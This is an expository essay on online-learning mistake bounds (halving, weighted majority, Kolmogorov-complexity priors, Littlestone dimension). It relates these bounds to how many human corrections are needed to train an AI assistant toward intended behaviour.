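# Mistake bounds that depend on how simple the target is, and what they imply for correcting AI behaviour

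## Prediction, mistakes and description length

A mistake bound is a guaranteed limit on the total number of wrong predictions a learner will ever make, whatever order the cases arrive in. A learner is any procedure that makes predictions and revises them when they turn out wrong. Learning theorists have studied such bounds since the 1970s, mostly for abstract classes of yes-or-no rules.

Developers usually cannot write down in full how they want an AI system to behave, so when someone notices a mistake, they train the system further towards the right answer. Mistake bounds bear on how many of these corrections are needed. Mathematically, the answer depends on how the learner spreads its initial belief over the possible behaviours. For some learners, the number of corrections grows with the number of possible behaviours, which is enormous for a modern neural network. For others, it depends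 on how simple the intended behaviour is, and the number of alternatives hardly matters.

### Trials, labels and mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) set out the online protocol in the form that textbooks still use. Learning is a sequence of trials. On each trial, the learner receives an instance, which is a description of one case, and predicts 0 or 1. It then finds out whether the prediction was right. Because there are only two possible answers, this also tells it the label, which is the correct answer for that case. A mistake is a trial on which the prediction and the label differ. A single function, called the target, gives the correct label on every trial, but the learner does not know which function it is.

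The learner is tested on each case before learning from it. There is no separate training phase, so mistakes are counted from the first trial.

For an AI assistant that must either carry out or refuse each request, the instance is the request with its context, the prediction is what the assistant does, and the label is the overseer's verdict on what it should have done. A mistake is then an observed failure followed by a correction. Failures that nobody sees are not counted, and a wrong verdict breaks the setup, but the basic mathematics assumes that neither happens. A system that writes text has far more than two possible responses, but a series of yes-or-no predictions can represent any of them, as long as the correction supplies the right answer rather than only indicating that the answer was wrong.

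Littlestone's bounds hold for every sequence of instances, including one that an adversary picks to cause as many mistakes as possible. This is a much stronger guarantee than most in statistics, which usually assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give spam filtering as an example where this assumption fails, because senders adapt to the filter.

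A bound this general does not limit when the mistakes occur. Littlestone gives the example of an instance that repeats arbitrarily many times. The learner gets it right each time, then meets new instances that it does not yet know how to handle. So if a bound allows 50 mistakes and the learner has made 10, a million correct trials in a row do not rule out the other 40, because those trials may all have been alike.

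Some restriction on the labels is still necessary, because an adversary could otherwise wait for each prediction and declare the opposite correct, making every trial a mistake. In the standard restriction, called the realisable case, the learner starts with a class of hypotheses (candidate functions from instances to labels), at least one of which agrees with every label. The adversary may still choose the instances and which hypothesis is correct.

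### Halving the hypotheses

Suppose the class is finite, with N hypotheses. An obvious way to learn is to pick any hypothesis consistent with the labels so far, follow it until it errs, and then pick another. Each mistake rules out at least the hypothesis in use, so the learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes. This bound is poor, and the learner can actually reach it.

The halving algorithm does far better by predicting with the majority of the hypotheses consistent with every label so far. Each mistake therefore rules out at least half of them. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M hypotheses remain. The target is always among them, so N/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log2 N.

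With a million hypotheses, log2 N is about 19.9, so the halving learner makes at most 19 mistakes. The first mistake leaves at most 500,000 hypotheses, the tenth at most 976, and the nineteenth at most one, which must be the target. The learner that follows one hypothesis at a time has a bound of 999,999. Doubling the class to two million adds one mistake to the halving learner's bound and a million to the other learner's.

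(The idea is older than its name. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, trace this kind of scheme to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972.)

log2 N is an upper bound, and some classes can be learned with far fewer mistakes. Littlestone gives the example of a class with one function for each point, which outputs 1 at that point and 0 everywhere else. The majority vote is 0 almost everywhere, and the first label of 1 identifies the target, so the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake however many functions there are. On the same class, a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time can make N − 1 mistakes, because an adversary can keep presenting the point where the current hypothesis outputs 1 and labelling it 0, which removes only one function per mistake.

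The log2 N bound is tight for some other classes. A class that contains every possible way to label n instances has N = 2^n members. An adversary can call each of the learner's n predictions wrong, because some hypothesis in the class will fit whatever labels result. No deterministic learner can therefore guarantee fewer than n = log2 N mistakes on such a class.

### When the class is enormous

The halving bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so it is small for a million hypotheses but still very large for a neural network. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that any class with a finite number of parameters, each stored to finite precision, is a finite class, so the halving bound applies to it in principle. A network with one billion parameters (small by current standards) at 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Many settings compute the same function,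 but counting settings gives a bound of 16 billion mistakes. At one correction per second, correcting that many mistakes would take about 500 years.

The bound still holds at this size, but it is too large to be reassuring. It also doesn't distinguish easy targets from hard ones. The rule "refuse everything" takes two words to state, while some other setting of the same network computes a function that can't be written down in less than two gigabytes. The halving bound is 16 billion mistakes for both, because every hypothesis gets one vote and the bound depends only on the number of hypotheses.

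Nobody could run the algorithm on such a class anyway. It has to consult every surviving hypothesis on every trial, and *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that even programs of up to 1,000 bits outnumber the atoms in the visible universe. The halving bound describes how far labels can narrow down a set of possibilities with unlimited computation. It doesn't establish whether a real training procedure extracts that much information from its corrections.

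### Unequal votes

Littlestone and Warmuth explicitly aim to make fewer mistakes on some functions in a class than on others, for example on those a designer considers simpler. This requires giving the hypotheses unequal starting weights.

Before the first trial, each hypothesis h receives a prior weight w(h), its share of the learner's initial belief, and the weights sum to at most 1. The halving algorithm corresponds to giving each of the N hypotheses an equal weight of 1/N. With unequal weights, the learner predicts whatever the hypotheses with more total weight predict. In the realisable case, this weighted vote makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the target, so the bound depends on the target's weight rather than on N.

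This allows infinite classes, where halving cannot start. The shares must be unequal, since any positive share repeated endlessly sums to more than 1. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives two ways to spread belief over an endless list of hypotheses. The nth can receive 2^-n or 6/(π²n²). Both series sum to 1, but the second gives far more weight to hypotheses late in the list. The thousandth hypothesis has log2(1/w) equal to 1,000 under the first scheme and about 21 under the second.

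If the hypotheses are listed in an arbitrary order, their weights are arbitrary too. Ideally, a rule would assign weight according to how simple each hypothesis is, without anyone having to rank them by hand.

### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

Description length gives such a rule. We first choose a language that describes every hypothesis as a string of bits. The length L of that string is the hypothesis's description length. The choice of language matters because a target with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. The natural idea is to give each hypothesis the weight 2^-L, so that every extra bit halves its weight.

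This fails for an unrestricted language because the weights sum to more than 1. The two strings of length 1 have weight 1/2 each, which already adds up to 1. The four strings of length 2 add another 1, and so do the strings of every greater length.

The remedy is a prefix code, a set of codewords in which none is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form one. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1, so no fifth codeword can be added. More generally, the sum of 2^-L over all the codewords in any prefix code is at most 1, which is known as the Kraft inequality.

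*Understanding Machine Learning* proves that the weights sum to at most 1 by imagining a fair coin tossed repeatedly, with each result written down as 0 or 1, until the string so far is a codeword. A particular codeword of length L comes up with probability 2^-L, because the tosses have to match all L of its bits and the prefix condition ensures that no shorter codeword ends the process first. Only one codeword can come up in any run, so these probabilities, which equal the weights, sum to at most 1.

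Any prefix code over hypotheses is also a prior. A hypothesis with an L-bit description gets weight w = 2^-L, so a 20-bit description gives a weight of about one in a million. Since log2(1/w) = L, the weighted vote makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the target's description. If that description is 5,000 bits long, the limit is 5,000 mistakes, even when the class also holds 2^16,000,000,000 other functions. This limit holds only for a learner that votes with those weights.

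Real programming languages fit easily into this scheme. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, take all Python programs as the hypothesis class and make them prefix-free by ending each program with a special symbol. Another method puts the program's length in front of it. Roos's *Information-Theoretic Modeling* writes that length in binary, doubles each digit, and adds the pair 01 to mark where the length ends. Making a long program prefix-free adds very little to its length; for a program of a million bits, the length takes 20 binary digits, so the header is 42 bits.

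### The shortest program

A hypothesis usually has many descriptions. A programmer can pad a program with lines that do nothing, or write it clumsily, and the length of one particular version reflects the programmer as much as the function. Kolmogorov complexity removes this slack by taking the shortest version. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define it for a string x as

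K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program it receives as input, and p ranges over the programs that make U output x. For a hypothesis, K is the length of the shortest program that computes its labels from the instances.

Their example compares two thousand-digit numbers. One is a thousand 9s, which a phrase of about 25 characters describes completely. The other is random, and its shortest complete description is roughly the number itself. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is much shorter, but it fits a vast number of strings, so it doesn't identify this one. K therefore depends on pattern rather than size, and an enormous lookup table has low complexity if a short rule generates its entries.

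When the programs for U form a prefix code, the Kraft inequality applies, so 2^-K is a valid prior over all computable hypotheses. It gives each one some weight and gives the simplest ones the most.

The catch is that no program can compute K. Suppose that one could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If this program is itself shorter than a million bits, it has just printed a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. (If the supposed calculator of K is too bulky for this, raise the threshold to a billion or a trillion. That adds only a few digits to the program.)

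The length of any program that produces the right output is still an upper bound on K. A shorter program gives a tighter bound, but no general procedure can determine whether a program is the shortest. In practice, people choose a specific code and use its lengths in place of K. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a C++ program's size after compression with gzip, a common file compressor.

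We can use a mistake bound without knowing K exactly, because any program that computes the target gives an upper limit on K. Suppose someone exhibits a 5,000-bit program, on the chosen machine, that computes the target. Then K is at most 5,000, and a weighted vote with weights 2^-K makes at most 5,000 mistakes, whether or not a shorter program exists. It is much harder to support the claim that a target has no short description, because even years of failed searching would not show that none exists.

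## How a weighted vote turns prior weight into a mistake bound

To prove that a weighted vote makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes in the realisable case, we track the surviving weight, which is the total weight of the hypotheses that agree with every label so far.

The surviving weight starts at 1 or less. The learner always predicts with the heavier side, so when it makes a mistake, the hypotheses that were wrong hold at least half of the surviving weight. The label rules out all of them, so each mistake at least halves the surviving weight, and after M mistakes it is at most 2^-M. No label ever rules out the target, so the surviving weight is also at least the target's prior weight, w. Hence w ≤ 2^-M, or M ≤ log2(1/w).

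Suppose one hypothesis in a class has weight 1/4 and another has weight 2^-40, about one part in a trillion. The learner makes at most 2 mistakes if the first is the target and at most 40 if the second is. It runs the same procedure either way, so it doesn't need to know which is the target.

The learner makes no more mistakes once the target holds more than half of the surviving weight, because the other hypotheses together can't outvote it. Many other hypotheses may still be unrefuted at that point, and they may disagree with the target on instances that haven't come up yet, so the learner can stop making mistakes without ever identifying the target.

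Correct predictions also help, since a label can refute hypotheses that lost the vote. This shrinks the surviving weight without costing a mistake, so the actual count is often below the bound. (The bound doesn't depend on it. Littlestone and Warmuth note that their bounds hold whether the learner adjusts the weights after every trial or only after mistakes.)

If several hypotheses agree with all the labels, w can be their combined weight. When all n hypotheses have equal weight and k of them are never wrong, Littlestone and Warmuth give the bound as log2(n/k). The billion-parameter network's bound of 16 billion mistakes covers the case where only one setting computes the target. If one setting in a trillion computes it, a vote among all the settings makes at most 39 mistakes.

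### When the best hypothesis is sometimes wrong

Eliminating every hypothesis that errs is fragile because a single wrong label removes the target for good, and if the labels contradict every hypothesis, none are left to vote. Littlestone and Warmuth's Weighted Majority Algorithm instead multiplies the weight of each erring hypothesis by a fixed factor β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. A positive β avoids both problems, while setting β to 0 gives elimination again.

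The proof needs only small changes. Suppose the learner wrongly predicts 0. Let q0 be the total weight on 0 and q1 the total weight on 1, so q0 is at least q1. The update changes the total from q0 + q1 to βq0 + q1. Since q0 is at least half the old total, the new total is at most (1+β)/2 times the old one. After M mistakes, the total is at most ((1+β)/2)^M.

Now take any hypothesis with prior weight w that gets m labels wrong. It loses a factor of β at most m times, so its final weight is at least wβ^m. This can't exceed the total, so wβ^m ≤ ((1+β)/2)^M. Taking logarithms gives

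M ≤ (log(1/w) + m log(1/β)) / log(2/(1+β)).

With β = 1/2, a 20-bit hypothesis and m = 10, the numerator in base 2 is 20 + 10 = 30, and the denominator is log2(4/3), about 0.415. The quotient is about 72.3, so the learner makes at most 72 mistakes. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, writes the same bound for n equally weighted hypotheses as 2.41(m + log2 n).

The best β depends on how many wrong labels to expect. For a 20-bit hypothesis, the formula gives these limits:

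| β | m = 0 | m = 10 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | no bound | no bound |
| 0.1 | 23 | 61 | 3,874 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 72 | 2,457 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 290 | 2,324 |

A small β works well when nearly all the labels fit the right hypothesis. With β near 1, the learner makes many more mistakes while finding that hypothesis, but each wrong label adds fewer mistakes, falling towards two as β approaches 1. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than two mistakes per wrong label, because an adversary can take an instance on which two hypotheses disagree, present it 2m + 1 times, and declare the learner wrong every time. One of the two labels then appears at most m times, so the hypothesis that predicted the other label is wrong at most m times, while the learner is wrong 2m + 1 times.

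The bound holds for every hypothesis at once, so the learner is held to the lowest one, which may not come from the hypothesis that fits best. With β = 1/2, each mistake a hypothesis makes adds as much to the bound as one extra bit of description. A 5-bit rule that is wrong ten times limits the learner to 36 mistakes, while an exact 20-bit rule limits it to 48. Simple approximations to a complicated target therefore lower the bound, provided their exceptions rarely come up.

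Littlestone and Warmuth also handle a target that changes partway through, as it would if an overseer adopted a new policy. The basic algorithm can shrink a hypothesis's weight so much that the weight takes a long time to recover if that hypothesis later becomes the right one. Their variant stops shrinking a weight once it falls below a fixed fraction of the average. Each change of target then adds a term proportional to log n to the mistake bound, where n is the number of hypotheses. But the guarantee requires every hypothesis to start near or above that threshold, so the bound again depends on the number of hypotheses, and much of the benefit of unequal starting weights is lost.

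### Infinite classes

These proofs don't use the number of hypotheses, so they work for an infinite class as long as the weights sum to at most 1. The result goes back to Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), in *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (later papers mostly spell the names Barzdin and Freivalds). Their learner has an infinite list of computable functions and predicts the values of one of them in order, seeing each value after predicting it. If the function is the i-th on the list, the learner makes about log2 i mistakes.

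A simple choice of weights already comes within a factor of two. Suppose the i-th function has weight 1/(i(i+1)), which gives weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These sum to 1 because each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so neighbouring terms cancel. The bound for the i-th function is then log2(i(i+1)), or about 2 log2 i, which allows 19 mistakes for the thousandth function and 39 for the millionth. Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, use weights that fall only slightly faster than 1/i, which reduces the bound to log2 i + log2 log2 i plus smaller terms. For the millionth function, the two main terms add up to about 24.

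How useful this is depends on the order of the list. In one of the paper's examples, the learner faces a black box containing a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and produces an output symbol for each input symbol. The list uses a natural order, with machines that have fewer states first. With two input symbols and k states, the learner makes about k log2 k mistakes, or roughly 660 for a machine with 100 states. Exhaustive search gives a limit of the order of k^k, which for 100 states is a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The paper also proves that no learner can improve on the leading term k log2 k.

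An actual computer can't add up infinitely many weights on each trial. Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm WMI2, which adapts Barzdin and Freivalds's method, votes with only a finite active pool, consisting of the first l hypotheses on the list. The pool grows only after mistakes:

1. The algorithm starts with enough hypotheses that the combined weight of all the others is small.
2. It predicts by a weighted vote within the pool. If the vote is very close, it may predict either way, so it can work with rounded weights.
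3. After a mistake, it multiplies the weights of the erring pool members by β. It then extends the pool until the weight left outside is small again compared with the new, lower limit on the total. New members join at their original weights, even if earlier labels contradicted them.

The hypotheses outside the pool could have changed the vote only when it was close, so each mistake still removes nearly half of the total weight. In the realisable case with β = 0, the shortfalls from half together add only one mistake to the bound, which is 1 + log2(1/w) when the weights sum to 1.

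The weights also determine how much computation the learner needs. With weights 1/(i(i+1)) and β = 0, the pool holds 270,335 hypotheses after 10 mistakes and about 969 million after 20. With weights 2^-i, it holds only 30 after 20 mistakes, but the bound for the millionth hypothesis rises from 40 mistakes to 1,000,001. Freivalds and colleagues find a similar trade-off for any method that works on every list. If the learner has seen m values and may look up at most 2^m entries in the list before its next prediction, it can't guarantee much better than 2 log2 i mistakes. With m^m look-ups, the leading term falls to log2 i. To reduce the excess over log2 i to a fixed multiple of log2 log2 i, the number of look-ups must grow doubly exponentially. A limit of 2^(2^m) is enough, which is a 309-digit number for m = 10.

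### Drawing one hypothesis at random

Instead of voting, the learner can draw one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and use its prediction. In the realisable case, this is posterior sampling. The expected number of mistakes is then at most ln(1/w), about 0.69 times log2(1/w). For a 20-bit target, this bound is 13.9 mistakes on average, compared with a limit of 20 for the vote.

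To derive this, let F be the share of the surviving weight that is wrong on a given trial. The learner errs with probability F. After seeing the label, it removes that share, whether or not it erred. This multiplies the surviving weight by 1 − F, which is at most e^-F. After all the trials, the surviving weight is at most e raised to minus the sum of the Fs. It is also at least w, so the sum of the Fs, which is the expected number of mistakes, is at most ln(1/w).

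Charikar explains the improvement with a trial on which slightly more than half of the weight is wrong. The vote is certain to fail, while the random draw fails only about half the time. The vote does better on easy trials. If 1% of the surviving weight is wrong, the vote is certain to be right and the random draw has a 1% chance of error.

Littlestone and Warmuth also bound the chance that a single run makes far more mistakes than average. If the draws are independent of each other and of the instances and labels, the probability of more than 2b mistakes is at most e^(-b/3), where b is the bound on the average number of mistakes. For a 20-bit target, the chance of more than 27 mistakes is less than 1%.

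The general algorithm also has a randomised version, which makes at most (ln(1/w) + m ln(1/β)) / (1 − β) mistakes in expectation. In the earlier example with β = 1/2, 20 bits and 10 wrong labels, this bound is about 41.6, compared with 72 for the deterministic version. As β approaches 1, the number of mistakes that each wrong label adds to the bound falls towards one instead of two.

Podnieks showed in 1975 that the learner doesn't have to draw a new hypothesis on every trial. It can keep one until a label refutes it, then draw another from those still consistent with the labels, and still satisfy the ln(1/w) bound. Maass later found this independently for equal weights. This result assumes that the sequence of instances and labels doesn't depend on the learner's draws. Suppose Littlestone's class of functions that each output 1 at a single point has a million members. The expected number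 of mistakes is at most 13.8 on a sequence fixed in advance, but an adversary who can see the current hypothesis can force 999,999.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, show that learners that draw a single hypothesis at random are suboptimal even in the realisable case. For n hypotheses with no other structure, the best randomised learner makes about half as many mistakes on average as the best deterministic one. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a rule by Vovk that achieves this factor of two by converting the weights into probabilities differently. Its bound in the realisable case is half of log2(1/w), or 10 mistakes for a 20-bit target.

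### More than two possible labels

With more than two possible labels, the learner predicts the label with the most surviving weight behind it, which may be far less than half. A mistake still removes at least half of the surviving weight, because the learner discards every hypothesis that didn't predict the correct label. The correct label had no more weight behind it than the predicted one, and the two shares can't sum to more than 1, so the hypotheses that were right held at most half. Freivalds and colleagues prove the log2(1/w) bound for functions with any number of possible values.

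Often the mistake removes much more than half of the surviving weight. Suppose an assistant has to pick one of 1,024 appointment slots, and the surviving weight is spread evenly over them. If the assistant picks wrongly and its user names the right slot, only 1/1,024 of that weight survives. This correction removes as much weight as ten mistakes that each halve it, so it is worth 10 bits. In general, a mistake is worth log2(1/q) bits, where q is the share of the surviving weight that was on the correct label. Over all the mistakes, these values sum to at most log2(1/w).

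For a target with a 5,000-bit description, the vote therefore makes at most 5,000 mistakes if each correction provides only one bit of information, but at most 500 if each provides ten. The bound of 5,000 holds however uninformative the corrections are. A long correction doesn't necessarily provide many bits, because the amount depends on how few of the surviving hypotheses predicted it.

The gain disappears if the user says only that the slot was wrong. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) compares the two kinds of feedback for learners that vote and discard hypotheses the feedback contradicts. When the feedback doesn't name the right label, the learner can discard only the hypotheses that predicted the label it guessed. With 1,024 labels, these may hold just 1/1,024 of the weight, so the same halving argument gives a bound of about 1,024 × ln(1/w),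 or 3.5 million mistakes for the 5,000-bit target.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives a starker example, in which the learner must guess a hidden string of L bits. If the feedback shows only whether the whole string is right, the learner may need 2^L attempts, which is over a million for 20 bits. Feedback that shows which bits are wrong reveals the entire string after one attempt.

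Feedback that shows the intermediate steps can also lower the limit on mistakes. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a learner that predicts the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a chain, where a fixed unknown rule produces each token from the ones before it. Suppose the best learner for single tokens makes at most d mistakes. If the feedback contains the whole correct chain, d is still the limit for chains of any length, because the first wrong token in the learner's chain is an ordinary single-token mistake, which the feedback corrects. If the feedback contains only the last token, the limit can grow in proportion to d times the logarithm of the chain's length.

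The analysis so far assumes one correct answer per instance, but a request for a poem or code has many. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves a similar bound for such tasks. The learner must produce a new valid string on each trial, and it makes a mistake when its string is invalid. It then sees an example of a valid string but is not told whether its own was valid.

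The learner gives a weight to each candidate language, meaning each possible set of valid strings. It scores each unseen string by the total weight of the languages that contain it, and outputs the string with the highest score. After seeing the example, it drops every language that excludes the example, then doubles the weight of each remaining language that excludes its own output. If the output was a mistake, the true language is among those it doubles. The example scored no higher than the output, so the learner drops at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never grows. If the total starts at 1, a true language with starting weight w can therefore double at most log2(1/w) times, so the learner makes at most that many mistakes. For an infinite list of languages, the learner uses a growing active pool, and the bound also includes the number of trials before the true language joins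 it.

With suitable weights and a fast-growing pool, the number of mistakes for the i-th language is on the order of log i, but the last mistake can come later. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any algorithm that matches the best earlier guarantees on when mistakes end must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i.

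## Why making some targets cheap makes others expensive

A designer who expects to want certain behaviours can give them more prior weight, so that each takes fewer corrections to reach. But prior weights sum to at most 1, so the extra weight has to come from other hypotheses, whose mistake bounds then rise. Littlestone and Warmuth work out which combinations of bounds are possible.

Let M_i be the most mistakes the designer will accept if the i-th function in the class is the target. A weighted vote can meet all these limits at once whenever the sum of 2^-M_i over the class is less than 2. The designer gives the i-th function a starting weight of 2^-M_i, and the learner eliminates every function that errs. Because the total weight starts below 2, the usual halving argument gives fewer than M_i + 1 mistakes when the i-th function is the target, which means at most M_i. (The starting weights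 may sum to more than 1 here, because only their ratios affect the vote.)

For some classes, no deterministic learner can do better. Littlestone and Warmuth prove this for classes that are "shattered by their domain", which means that for every way of assigning a 0 or 1 to each function, some instance makes the functions output exactly those values. For example, if three functions output the first, second and third bits of a string, an adversary can make them output 0, 1 and 1 by presenting the string 011. On such a class, the limits that any deterministic learner guarantees must satisfy the same condition, that the sum of 2^-M_i is less than 2.

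So the limits share a fixed budget, and the total they use must stay below 2. A limit of 10 mistakes uses 1/1,024, so 2,047 targets can have that limit but 2,048 cannot. If the designer wants one of the 2,047 to be learned with no mistakes, that target uses 1, and the other 2,046 fit into what remains if their limits rise to 11.

Favouring one target therefore means only one extra mistake for each of the others, but it is impossible to favour a large share of the class. Fewer than 2^(M+1) targets can have a limit of M or less, so in a class of 2^1000 functions, fewer than one in 2^499 can have a limit of 500 or less.

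Unequal weights can lower the average mistake limit only slightly. The condition on the sum implies that the average over n functions is more than log2 n − 1, and equal weights already achieve log2 n or less. Steeply unequal weights can make the average much worse. With a thousand functions, equal weights give each a limit of 9. If each function instead has half the weight of the one before, the limits run from 0 to 999 and average 499.5. Unequal weights are therefore useful only if the designer has some idea of which targets are likely.

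### How the adversary enforces the budget

Suppose a learner guarantees no mistakes on the function that outputs the first bit, and at most 1 on each of the other two. These limits use 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, so the learner must exceed one of them. The adversary presents 011. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary declares the label to be 0. The first function is consistent with that label, so the learner has made a mistake on a function whose limit is 0. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary declares the label to be 1, which leaves the second and third functions with one mistake each. The adversary then presents 010, on which these two functions disagree, and declares the learner wrong again. The learner has now made two mistakes on the one remaining function, whose limit is 1.

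The general proof works the same way. The adversary gives each function the weight 2^-M_i. On each trial, it presents an instance that splits the remaining weight about equally, which shattering makes possible, and declares the learner's prediction wrong. Because all the weights are powers of two, the split can be even enough that a total weight starting at 2 or more is still at least 2^(1−t) after t trials. The adversary stops when one function holds more than half of the remaining weight. That function's weight is more than 2^-t, so its limit M_i is less than t. The function agrees with every label, so it could be the target, yet the learner has made t mistakes.

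The result extends to infinite lists. Littlestone and Warmuth use the list whose i-th function outputs the i-th bit of a string, or 0 if the string is too short. Any finite part of this list is shattered, so no learner can have a single limit on mistakes that holds for every function on it. For infinitely many i, the limit for the i-th function must exceed log2 i + log2 log i. Barzdin and Freivalds's learner has a bound with the same two leading terms, so it is close to the best possible for a list in arbitrary order.

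The constraint on the mistake limits M_i closely resembles the Kraft inequality for prefix codes. If every limit is raised by 1, the sum of 2^-(M_i + 1) is below 1, so there is a prefix code with codewords of lengths M_i + 1. On a shattered class, then, choosing which targets to learn with few mistakes amounts to choosing which ones get short descriptions.

Littlestone and Warmuth point out that the condition is strong, because n functions need at least 2^n different instances. For 2,047 functions, requests of 2,047 bits (about 256 characters) would be long enough. But a class of 2^16,000,000,000 functions would need requests of at least 2^16,000,000,000 bits. The theorem could apply to some of the behaviours a large network can represent, but not to all of them together.

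### Long descriptions that take one correction

In a class that isn't shattered, a target with a long description can be very easy to learn. Suppose an assistant should accept every request except one, a particular random 1,000-digit code. Describing this rule takes about 3,322 bits. But a learner that accepts everything until it is corrected makes only one mistake, because the request it is corrected on is the code itself.

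This is one of Littlestone's single-point functions. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that the one-mistake limit holds even for an infinite class of them. With a limit of 1 for each function, four functions would use up the budget of 2. The budget doesn't apply because no two of these functions output 1 on the same instance, so the adversary can't split the weight as it needs to.

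Badly chosen weights can prevent the learner from taking advantage of this structure. Suppose the prior gives the functions weights 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. Each function outweighs all the later ones together, so the vote is no better than following one function at a time. If the target is the thousandth function, an adversary can force 999 mistakes, even though the target would be easy to learn with better weights.

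The one-mistake guarantee also requires the learner to respond fully to a single label. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much any one example can affect the predictions. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (2026) gives lower bounds for private learners on a class of single-point functions, and shows that the number of mistakes private learning requires can grow as a power of log T over T trials.

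The class of all 1,024 possible labellings of ten instances isn't shattered by its domain either. A learner that remembers the labels it has seen and predicts 0 on every new instance makes one mistake for each 1 in the target. That is at most 10 mistakes, and 5 on average over the class. On a shattered class of the same size, the average mistake limit would have to exceed 9.

### Littlestone dimension

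The Littlestone dimension determines how hard a class is, rather than the number of functions or the lengths of their descriptions. The adversary can plan its instances in advance as a branching tree, with one instance to start and a separate choice of next instance for each label. A plan with d levels works if every one of the 2^d possible sequences of labels fits some hypothesis in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which a working plan exists, or infinity if there is no largest.

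An adversary with a working plan of depth d can declare every prediction wrong for d trials, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes. Littlestone also gave a learner that never makes more than d mistakes. For each possible label, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the hypotheses that would remain, then predicts the label with the higher dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. If it didn't, the hypotheses remaining under either label would have the full dimension d, and joining their two plans under the current instance would give a working plan of depth d + 1, which the dimension rules out.

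The single-point functions have dimension 1. Once a label of 1 appears, only one function is left, so a second level can't branch both ways. A class of N functions has dimension at most log2 N, because dimension d requires a different function for each of the 2^d label sequences.

Some useful classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the class of rules that output 1 for every number above some whole-number cut-off. The adversary can force any finite number of mistakes by repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs, so no single bound covers all the targets. But each target can still have its own finite bound. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) proves that a class allows such bounds exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension, meaning that its hypotheses can be sorted into a numbered list of groups, each with finite dimension.

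For one direction of the proof, if a learner has a finite mistake bound for every target, we can group the targets by their bounds. There is one group for each whole number n, and its dimension is at most n. For the other direction, Lu runs a separate optimal learner for each group and adds the group's number to that learner's count of mistakes so far. On each trial, the combined learner follows the learner with the lowest total. If the target is in group k, which has dimension d, the combined learner makes at most (d + k)² mistakes.

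Every class of computer programs qualifies, because programs can be listed and each can form its own group. The class of cut-offs at real numbers between 0 and 1 does not qualify, because for any deterministic learner there is a real cut-off and a sequence of instances on which the learner is wrong every time.

Lu's result concerns whether finite bounds exist, and those bounds can be much lower than (d + k)². If the target is in the thousandth group, which has dimension 5, Lu's bound is about a million mistakes. For the same target, a vote among the groups' learners, with weights 1/(k(k+1)) and β = 1/2, makes at most 60. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) uses such a vote to prove a bound of 3d + 3 log k for k classes of dimension d.

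When hypotheses are divided into groups, the mistake bound for a target has two parts, one for finding its group and one for learning within it. Lu notes that smaller groups reduce the second part but increase the number of groups to search. Description length is the extreme case in which every hypothesis is its own group. The resulting bound can greatly overstate how many corrections are needed.

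### Who gets the short descriptions

When the weights come from description lengths, the choice of language decides which targets get low mistake bounds. For Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem limits this effect. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives an interpreter, so changing machines adds at most the interpreter's length to any hypothesis's complexity. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A few hundred extra mistakes would matter little for a 5,000-bit target but would make up most of the bound for a 20-bit one.

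The theorem doesn't require the machines to be reasonable. As *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains, anyone can build a universal machine that gives a chosen string a very short program. For instance, the program 0 could compute one favoured function, while a program starting with 1 runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary machine. The favoured function now has a 1-bit description, even if it previously took 16 billion bits. Every other function's description grows by at most one bit, so favouring a single target barely affects the others, as on a shattered class.

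A machine can also make an ordinary target's program very long. Suppose it assigns the programs 0, 10, 110 and so on to a million unwanted functions, and runs ordinary programs only after a million 1s. A target with a 5,000-bit program now needs 1,005,000 bits. The increase is still a constant, but it can cause real mistakes. Each unwanted function has at least as much weight as everything after it, so an adversary may be able to make the learner follow each of them in turn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same point about error bounds. If a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the bound can't guarantee fewer than m errors.

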